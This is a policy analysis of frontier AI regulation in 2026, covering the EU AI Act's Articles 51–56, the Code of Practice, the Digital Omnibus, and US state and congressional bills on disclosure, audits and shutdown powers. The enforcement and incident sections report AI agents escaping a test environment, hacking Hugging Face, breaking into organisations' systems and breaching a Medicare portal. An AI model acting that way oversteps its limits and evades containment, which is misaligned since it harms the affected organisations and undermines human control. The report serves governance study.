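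Parliament went further in June 2023 with a position that covered all "foundation models", as general-purpose models were usually called then, whatever their size. Developers would have had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have had to document the risks they couldn't remove and register their models in an EU database. This was a broad standard with a broad scope, since a small company's model would have come under the same duty as OpenAI's.

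France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper in November 2023, when the negotiations were nearly over. They argued that the risks came from how AI was used, not from the underlying models, and wanted codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding rules. Developers would have published "model cards" describing their models' capabilities and limitations, and would at first have faced no penalties for breaking a code.

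The three countries have nearly half the EU's population, but a blocking minority in the Council needs at least four countries, so they would have needed just one ally to formally block the law. Parliament's negotiators refused to leave the most powerful models to self-regulation, and on 9 December the two sides agreed on a compromise.

| Text | Models covered | Main duty | Who would supply the details |
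|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | None as such | None | Nobody |
| Council, December 2022 | General-purpose systems that might serve high-risk purposes | The high-risk requirements, in adapted form | The Commission, in later legislation |
| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation models | Reduce reasonably foreseeable risks | Technical standards and official guidance |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Foundation models | Publish model cards under a code of conduct | Mostly the developers |
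| Deal of December 2023 | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those with systemic risk | Documentation for all; assess and mitigate systemic risk for the top tier | A code of practice, then technical standards |

The compromise gave the three governments a narrower scope by applying Parliament's duty to reduce risk only to the top tier. They also got their codes, but as a way to comply with binding duties rather than a substitute for them. The central duty remained a broad standard of conduct. Leaving the details until later probably made the deal easier, because negotiators who disagreed about whether to regulate models at all would have struggled to agree on a list of safeguards in the same few weeks. This is an inference from the outcome, since the negotiations were private. Parliament formally approved the text in March 2024 and the Council in May.

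### What Articles 51 to 56 require

Articles 51 and 52 determine which models belong in the top tier. The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is a standard, and the compute threshold of 10^25 operations makes it easier to apply. A developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the Commission presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model's particular characteristics make it an exception, according to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

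The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. An annex lists factors to consider, including the model's size, its test results and whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it. This lets the Commission deal individually with the small but dangerous models that worried Newsom. The Commission can also change the compute threshold as technology develops.

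In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expected the numerical threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because regulators with few staff need a definite cutoff. He also noted that GPT-4 and similar models already qualified.

Article 53 requires developers of every general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These are mostly disclosure duties, and developers of open-source models are exempt from some of them unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

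Article 55 contains the conduct duties for the top tier. Developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, test their models using methods that reflect "the state of the art", protect them with an "adequate level" of cybersecurity, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The quoted phrases are standards, so a company can't tell from the text whether, for example, "without undue delay" means two days or two weeks.

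Article 56 provides for the codes of practice. It set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the first one and let the Commission write common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August, when the duties took effect. Developers do not have to follow a code, but under Article 55, those that follow neither a code nor an official technical standard must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying.

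*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the Act covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current US state law. Its penalties are also larger. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

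### How guidelines and the Code filled in the duties

The term "general-purpose AI model" needed explaining. The Act defines it as a model that displays "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) pointed out that, under a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of an EU law), models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, should count. Caputo still found it unclear in early 2025 whether the definition covered older models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3.

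The Commission largely answered his question in guidelines issued in July 2025. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. GPT-3 took about three times that much and GPT-2 far less, so only GPT-3 would qualify. A company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, a startup could use up to 10^25 to adapt it without becoming responsible for the whole model. The guidelines do not bind the EU's courts, but they show how the Commission intends to apply the law.

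The Code of Practice covers what developers must do. Thirteen independent experts chaired the drafting, and about a thousand people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months late but before the duties took effect. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for developers of all general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

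The drafters changed their approach to the broad duty of risk mitigation from one draft to the next. The first draft, in November 2024, was an outline that included open questions for readers. Under it, developers would describe in their safety frameworks which safeguards they would use as a risk became more severe. The second draft, a month later, was longer and added performance indicators for judging whether a company had kept its commitments. The third, in March 2025, dropped the separate indicators. It required safeguards that were proportionate to the risk and would reduce it to an acceptable level, and it gave examples of suitable measures.

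The final Code requires "appropriate" safety mitigations but still lets the developer choose them. Its optional examples include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users ask, and releasing a model to a few users before everyone else. The chosen mitigations must withstand attempts to defeat them, such as tricking a model into ignoring its training. The number of safety commitments fell from sixteen in the third draft to ten in the final text, partly because the drafters merged some of them.

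The duty to mitigate stayed broad, but the procedure around it became much more specific. A developer that signs the Code must define measurable levels for each systemic risk, based on what the model can do, and decide in advance which are unacceptable. It must then test the model, allow a margin for error, and hold back the release if the risk isn't acceptable.

Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as unacceptable if it could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and tests suggest that the developer's new model could. Under the Code, the developer may add safeguards and test again, but it can't release the model while its own assessment puts the risk at an unacceptable level. California's SB 53 would block the release only if the company had promised in its framework not to release such a model. The Code requires every signatory to have a rule of this kind, but each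 company still chooses its own definition of "unacceptable". A developer with a lax definition could therefore release a riskier model, unless the Commission rejected the definition.

The drafters were more exact about reporting incidents. They replaced "without undue delay" with deadlines that depend on the type of harm:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
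- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

A company that follows the Code has to report stolen weights even if the theft has not yet injured anyone, which neither California nor New York requires. Deadlines were easier to agree on than safeguards because setting a deadline doesn't require knowing how to control an AI model.

Outside testing was more contentious. CSIS notes that the Act does not require third-party evaluations. The Code does require independent evaluators to test models with systemic risk, but it allows exceptions, such as when a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The definition of a qualified evaluator was also left for later. The European Commission called for experts to join a workshop on it, since the credibility of the evaluations depends on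 who does them.

### Who signed the Code

The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

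Article 55 still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the Code. If one of its models poses systemic risk, the company must convince the Commission that it complies in some other way, without an agreed text to point to. Signing also has a drawback, because it gives officials a detailed list of promises against which to check a company's behaviour. The Commission told signatories that it would focus on whether they kept to the Code and, in the first year, would treat those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

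xAI's choice is odd if one assumes that companies mainly fear broad safety duties. It accepted the chapter that can stop a release and rejected the ones on documentation and copyright. One company's decision is thin evidence, but it does suggest that a narrower duty is not always the more welcome one.

### The late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The Code is meant to be temporary. Under Article 55, developers may rely on it until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical document that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. (Despite the name, a harmonised standard consists largely of detailed specifications and is not a broad standard.) No harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists yet.

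The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or lending, depended on harmonised standards from the start. The rules require providers to manage risks, use suitable data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. In 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn these requirements into technical specifications by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. National delegations have to reach consensus on each document, and engineers who usually write specifications for lifts or toys had to work out how to test for risks to fundamental rights.

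The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. By the autumn of 2025 it was clear that many companies would have to comply before there was a technical standard to follow. In November the Commission proposed a postponement as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. It wanted the rules to start some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with final dates that would apply even if they were not. Parliament and the Council rejected the flexible start and fixed the dates in the law.

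The deadline for standalone high-risk systems has moved back sixteen months to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for systems inside products is now 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Negotiators agreed on the changes on 7 May 2026. They came into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

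The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the bodies that check whether products comply. These delays had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected. Passing broad duties first creates a risk that the details will be late. Companies can then argue that enforcing the duties is unfair, and their argument gets stronger as the deadline approaches.

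The Omnibus also made some substantive changes. It narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so that software added only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as high-risk on that ground. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

But the same law added a ban on marketing AI systems intended to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a system that wasn't built for this purpose if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it. The adequacy of safeguards depends partly on the state of the art, so legislators chose a broad standard for a conduct duty even while trying to simplify the Act. They explained the standard in some detail,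 though, with examples such as filtering images and training models to refuse.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini confirms that the Commission's powers over model developers started on 2 August 2026 as planned. One reason may be that the Code was ready, so developers couldn't say they had nothing to follow. It also helped that the duties affected about a dozen large companies rather than thousands of small ones, although this alone would not have protected the duties from a determined campaign.

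### Enforcement since August 2026

Articles 53 and 55 had applied since August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not fine anyone for violating them. The limits of this arrangement showed in the spring of 2026, when European officials wanted to examine Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss it with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because of the short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesman saying the Commission would make sure to get access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August.

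The Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines. It can also restrict a model or take it off the market. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

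Two incidents that summer gave the AI Office its first difficult cases. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

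In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could begin that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had not announced any fine under the model rules by then.

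The main doubt lawyers have raised in these cases is whether the Commission can act on something that happened during a test. Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as its release, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.

Much may depend on whether the company was already selling the escaped model in Europe. If it was, the exclusion is hard to apply, because the model had reached the market. If the model was unreleased, the company can argue that Article 55 did not yet apply to it. The Commission might answer that the company had to take the escape into account when it assessed the model for release. More exact wording about safeguards would not settle this dispute, because even a detailed rule on test environments would not apply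 to a model outside the law's scope.

Enforcing a broad duty also takes people who can judge a developer's safety work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office can draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a channel for whistleblowers. Even so, three civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on what developers report about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about test results and computing power.

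### Is a postponement like a veto?

Until its new start date, a postponed duty has the same effect on a company as a vetoed one. A firm that sells hiring software in Europe in early 2027 without managing its risks will not violate the Act's high-risk rules, because they won't apply yet. Job applicants will have to rely on older discrimination and data protection laws, much as Californians had to rely on negligence law after Newsom's veto.

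A delay also gives opponents time to ask for more changes. Colorado's legislature postponed its duty of care, then replaced it before it took effect. The EU could do the same before December 2027, particularly if the technical standards are late again. Companies would then repeat the argument that worked in 2026, and legislators who accepted it once might find it awkward to reject.

The EU's high-risk rules remain law and will start on the new dates unless the Commission proposes another change and both Parliament and the Council approve it. Opponents therefore have to assemble a majority to change them. Companies also have a reason to prepare in the meantime, though less of one if they expect another delay. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, by contrast, its supporters had to write a new bill and win every vote again, and they came back with much weaker duties.

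The EU did not postpone its duties for frontier models, so the comparison hardly applies to them. The closest thing to a veto was the objection France, Germany and Italy raised in November 2023. They objected before there was a final text, so Parliament could keep the binding duty by offering a smaller scope and a code of practice. Hochul's negotiation over the RAISE Act was similar in this respect, but she could reject the whole bill, whereas the three governments needed at least one more country to block the law. New York's legislators gave up the ban on releasing dangerous models, while the European Parliament kept a duty to mitigate their risks.

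## What followed the first disclosure laws in 2026?

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. By the end of the year, Illinois had copied most of it and added a yearly audit requirement, California had passed two laws about AI auditors, and the governor who vetoed SB 1047 was asking for the power to shut down dangerous models.

### SB 53's first year

The public can see only part of how SB 53 is working. Large developers must post their safety frameworks and transparency reports online. But the Act exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not produce its first yearly anonymised summary of them until 2027. An outsider therefore could not count the critical safety incidents that developers reported in 2026.

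In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to putting laws like SB 53 into practice. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, and one of its contributors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had both worked on the California report that shaped SB 53, and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. The guide is closer to a progress report by supporters of the approach than to an independent assessment.

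Ziosi and coauthors describe an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. A year on, they find that some risks that were hypothetical have now been documented. Models have exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. They want California to increase its supply of qualified evaluators, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

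They also list questions that California still has to settle, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a safety framework should be. A year after Newsom signed SB 53, people who had helped shape it were still discussing how much a company should write under each of the ten required topics.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is harsher. It claims that over two years each of the three leading developers "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments", and that developers have "allegedly reinterpreted" requirements they had set for themselves. ARI does not name the commitments, and part of that period came before SB 53, so this does not establish that anyone broke the law.

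California law can allow a company to back out of a commitment if it publishes and justifies the change, but reinterpreting a commitment is legally riskier. For example, a company that promised outside testing "before deployment" might decide that giving a model to 200 chosen customers doesn't count as deployment. The attorney general would then have to argue in court about the meaning of the company's own wording.

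### Illinois adds a yearly audit

In May 2026, Illinois legislators passed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and unanimously in the House. All five opponents were Republicans (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed the bill on 6 July.

Most of the Illinois Act comes from the California and New York laws. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Illinois took its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and its maximum fines from New York. Like California's law, the Act protects whistleblowers.

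The audit requirement is new. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the duty to publish a safety framework starts on the same day. The first auditors will therefore be checking frameworks that Illinois has only just begun to require, though the companies will have been publishing them in California for two years.

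The auditor may see any material reasonably necessary for the job. According to Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a California staff analysis that reviews the Illinois bill, the audit report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act
- any material deviation, the reason for it, and recommendations where they apply
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry them out
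- the method, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and publish a redacted copy with a summary.

Under California's SB 53, an official who wants to know whether a developer skipped a promised test has to get a tip from an employee or work it out from published documents. The Illinois attorney general will get a yearly list of the developer's deviations from its commitments, prepared by someone who has looked at the company's internal records.

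But the audit can only be as strict as the duties it covers. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could promise to do A, B, C and D, do all four, get an auditor to confirm it, and still release something risky. SB 1047 also required reasonable care, so its auditors would have had to judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough, whereas an Illinois auditor mostly has to check that they exist and match the company's description.

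Even so, the audit clause contains a standard. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have shown competence in the safety of frontier models. Accountants have had generally accepted standards for decades, but auditors of frontier models have almost none. TechNet complained to the state Senate that Illinois would be asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. This is a reasonable worry for 2028, though it is less serious when auditors check whether a company ran the tests it promised than it would be if they had to judge whether those tests were any good.

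### California writes rules for auditors first

California's legislature had tried to require AI audits several times. The Assembly committee lists SB 53, two chatbot bills and a health-care AI bill as having lost audit clauses that were in earlier versions. To explain this, it cites an opposition letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups, which described the AI auditing profession as "virtually non-existent". There were no common procedures, no professional body to discipline auditors, and too few people to do the work.

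On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that address this objection. Assembly Bill 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, and people can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency. A covered audit is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

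Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for "independent verification organisations", a more select group of assessors than ordinary auditors. The version that the Assembly committee considered in July provided for two kinds of standard. A minimum compliance standard would help ordinary auditors judge whether a system met the requirements of California law. The verification organisations would use an advanced safety standard to judge whether a system went well beyond those requirements and whether its remaining risk was "appropriate" given its uses, possible misuses and the people it affected.

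In the July version, a seven-member commission would have written both standards and reviewed them at least once a year. That version also stated that failing to meet one of the standards would not by itself make a company liable. The final bill's title no longer mentions a commission.

The two laws set out how auditors can qualify, but they do not require any frontier developer to hire one. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "California's new audit requirements", which could mislead readers. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum described the laws to MLex (2026) as infrastructure for audit duties that are likely to come later. The first such duty applies to companion chatbots rather than frontier models. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that SB 1119,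 which Newsom signed the next day, requires independent child safety audits of these chatbots.

Business groups opposed SB 813 as well. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It said established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of specialists over many years, would do better. That alternative can be slow, as the EU's late technical standards show. The Chamber also asked whether the commission's standards would be advice or, in practice, regulation made without the usual public consultation. That objection is harder to answer, because a later law can quickly make a voluntary standard compulsory by referring to it.

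### The September order and the November report

The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) alarmed the public. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could "kill all humans", and several industry leaders endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) describes the governor's executive order of 18 September as a response to this alarm.

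The order gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. Newsom asked how the state could place external safety evaluators at AI companies, have outsiders verify the companies' safety frameworks, and require a "kill switch" for emergencies. He also asked how to widen incident reporting to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent hackings. The order directed agencies to speed up their work on SB 813 and AB 1405 as well.

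The 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California, gives the report's main recommendations.

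The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards. Independent bodies would test models and verify compliance during training, development and deployment. Companies would need an independently verified plan for containing a model and shutting it down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026), the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to act against a system that had gone wrong.

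The report's most unusual proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The proposal would give the state standby authority to cap automated AI research once that research created a material risk of catastrophe. The campaign group AI Special Session quotes a line from the report, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately", and objects that it may be too late by the time the danger is clear.

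A cap could combine both legal forms. "Material risk of catastrophe" is a standard, and somebody would have to judge whether AI research had reached that point. The cap itself could be a number. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, mention limiting the share of computing power that a company may spend on research and development. If the limit were 40 percent, a company with a million chips could use 400,000 for research and would have to use the rest for something else, such as serving customers. An inspector could check that more easily than whether a company had been careful. The limit would still be crude, since the company might get more research out of each chip.

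### How much had SB 1047 already contained?

In 2024, Newsom vetoed earlier versions of several of these measures. The new versions generally leave more decisions to a state agency.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required level of safety | Reasonable care, with courts as final judge and yearly state guidance | Mandatory baseline standards from the state |
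| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut down copies they controlled; the attorney general could ask a court for an order | A verified shutdown plan; the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| Outside checks | A yearly audit of compliance | Independent testing and verification from training to deployment |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | A wider range of reportable incidents |
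| Automated AI research | No specific limit | Standby power to impose a cap |

The treatment of safety standards has changed most. Under the new plan, the legislature would again leave the content of the standards open, but an agency would specify it before any case reached court. Schuett and colleagues recommended a similar approach in 2024.

The standards' scope is less clear, because the press release describes them as standards for "all AI companies" without defining the term. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favourable reactions, includes one from AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, which agrees with the report that heavy spending on research and development should make a company a large frontier developer whatever its revenue. That change would close a gap in SB 53, under which a startup that spends $2 billion on research and sells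 nothing has only the lighter duties. It would not cover the small, specialised models that Newsom worried about in his veto message.

The report also leaves some difficult questions to the legislature. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised it but pointed out that it does not settle who selects or pays the independent verifiers. If each developer chooses and pays its own, a strict verifier risks losing the contract.

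None of this is law. Wolffe (2026) reported in *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* on 1 December that, according to Newsom, four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Newsom did not name them, but Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development. Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for laws he expected within months. He would have liked a special session, but the new legislature does not take office until 7 December, and his term ends in January. The decision will probably fall to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, who has called the report "a starting point that I will build on".

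### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress were also drafting bills. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly committee, the draft would have a federal centre write voluntary standards and license independent verification organisations. Large developers would have to hire one of these organisations twice a year to check their compliance and assess whether their safety frameworks were adequate. The second task goes beyond the Illinois audit and would leave a private verifier to decide what "adequate" means, at least until the federal centre offered guidance.

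Three stronger proposals followed by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in how much Congress would decide itself.

| Proposal | What Congress would fix | What the government would decide later |
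|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | A system of evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Whether a particular model is dangerous enough to block |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | That an advanced model needs approval before release | Whether to approve it |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Whether to block a model or limit how fast capabilities grow |

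Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim and colleagues. The bill leaves the most to case-by-case judgment, because the government could block a developer's model even though the developer had no binding federal safety standard to meet in advance. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator would also decide on each model, but would do so before release.

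In the SAFE AI Act, Congress would settle one important matter itself by making a company liable to a hospital if the company's agent broke into the hospital's computers without being told to. This is in effect a conduct duty, since it makes such accidents expensive, but it lets the company choose its safeguards. Maloy is the bill's only Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, a long delay given the bill's concern with the speed of AI progress.

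The Trump administration has meanwhile intervened without any such law, leaving developers in 2026 with neither a rule nor a stable standard for predicting federal policy. In June, according to ARI, it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls this "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme" and wants a clearly defined procedure instead. According to WilmerHale, by the end of September the president was meeting AI company executives who endorsed self-regulation.

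### Who should have the last word, Congress or the states?

A federal AI law could set a floor or a ceiling for state laws. If Congress required companies to report incidents within 15 days and that were a floor, New York and Illinois could keep their 72-hour deadlines. If it were a ceiling, it would preempt the state laws, and companies could ignore the shorter deadlines. Transformer reports that none of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so all three would set a floor.

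Supporters of a single national law argue that companies should not have to follow many sets of rules. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, made this argument against SB 813 and AB 1405, which it thought would give California its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills but, in the same statement, asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

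So far the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are largely consistent. DWT thinks their common core has become a national standard in practice, and legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Each state also lets a company comply with its law by following a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent, although Illinois will accept only a standard that requires audits at least as rigorous as its own.

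The argument for preemption will get stronger if California adopts the November recommendations. Three laws that require much the same document cause little difficulty. But if California capped automated research, or ordered the shutdown of a model used in all fifty states, it would affect the whole country, and people elsewhere could fairly ask why one state should decide.

ARI accepts a narrow form of preemption, but only if the federal law is strong. Its conditions include mandatory standards from a government authority, evaluation of models before release, and independent checks. Even then, it would let Congress displace state law only on the task Congress had taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, and it would preserve state negligence claims. These conditions guard against a federal law that imposes weak duties and bars states from going further, which would leave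 companies with fewer obligations than they have now.

President Trump is the main obstacle to any of the three bills. He issued the order against state AI laws and dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy". Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

### Did the disclosure laws or the incidents lead to stronger duties?

Supporters of disclosure laws can see 2026 as evidence that starting small worked. On this view, SB 53 gave other states a tested text, got companies used to writing frameworks, and created the duties that auditors need to check compliance against. Illinois also avoided most of the work of drafting rules by copying California's definitions.

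The dates support this reading on audits. Illinois legislators voted in May, and California's Senate first passed SB 813 in January, by 31 votes to 7. OpenAI did not disclose its models' escape until July, and the summer's incidents cannot explain either vote. But the Illinois bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, did cite other dangers: an "AI-inspired mass shooting", the use of AI to attack a water utility, and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

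A state does not seem to need a disclosure law before it sets up an official framework for AI auditing, either. WilmerHale counts Connecticut and Virginia as the first two states to set one up, and neither has a frontier law like California's. The incidents may also have helped SB 813 at the end. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records no votes against it when it returned to the Senate on 30 August, compared with seven in January. Legislators had amended the bill several times in between, so the incidents are only one possible reason.

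The evidence looks different for shutdown orders, baseline standards and caps. SB 53 had been law for almost a year, and Newsom had not proposed any of them. He ordered the review within weeks of the hackings, and his November press release cites "dozens of recent incidents" as background to the recommendations. The incidents also provided some of the evidence he had found missing from SB 1047, and he revived that bill's shutdown idea.

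It seems doubtful that SB 53 brought the incidents to light, which could have earned it part of the credit. Newsom asked how to extend incident reporting to events like the recent hackings, which suggests that he did not think the existing duty clearly covered them. One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Members of Congress also drafted bills to block dangerous models, even though Congress had never passed a disclosure law for frontier developers.

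Newsom asked for the stronger powers only after the incidents, though he had political reasons to look tough on AI companies before the summer. Johnson notes that many people expect him to run for president, and he has used the recommendations to attack Trump's record. Models also became much more capable in 2026, which would have worried legislators even if no agent had escaped.

The incidents have so far led to recommendations and draft bills, while the audit laws have been enacted. Alarm can fade before a legislature votes, and companies may object more strongly once they see exact wording. If California passes baseline standards in 2027, SB 53 will probably have made the drafting easier, because the state already defines a frontier developer and a catastrophic risk and has an office that receives reports.

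## Do broad bills fail because they are broad?

People who follow AI legislation often claim that broad bills fail while narrow disclosure rules pass. "Broad" can refer to scope, precision or type of duty, so the table classifies the main measures by all three.

| Measure | Scope | Precision of the main duty | Type of main duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Narrow: frontier developers | Broad standard: reasonable care | Conduct | Veto |
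| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Broad: makers and users of AI for important decisions | Broad standard: reasonable care | Conduct | Law, then repeal before it took effect |
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | Broad, though narrower than Colorado's | Broad standard: reasonable care | Conduct | Veto |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed (2025) | Narrow: frontier developers | Broad standard: no unreasonable risk | Conduct | Signature in exchange for a replacement |
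| Texas HB 149 (2025) | Broad: companies of every size | Mainly narrow: listed prohibitions that depend on intent | Conduct | Law |
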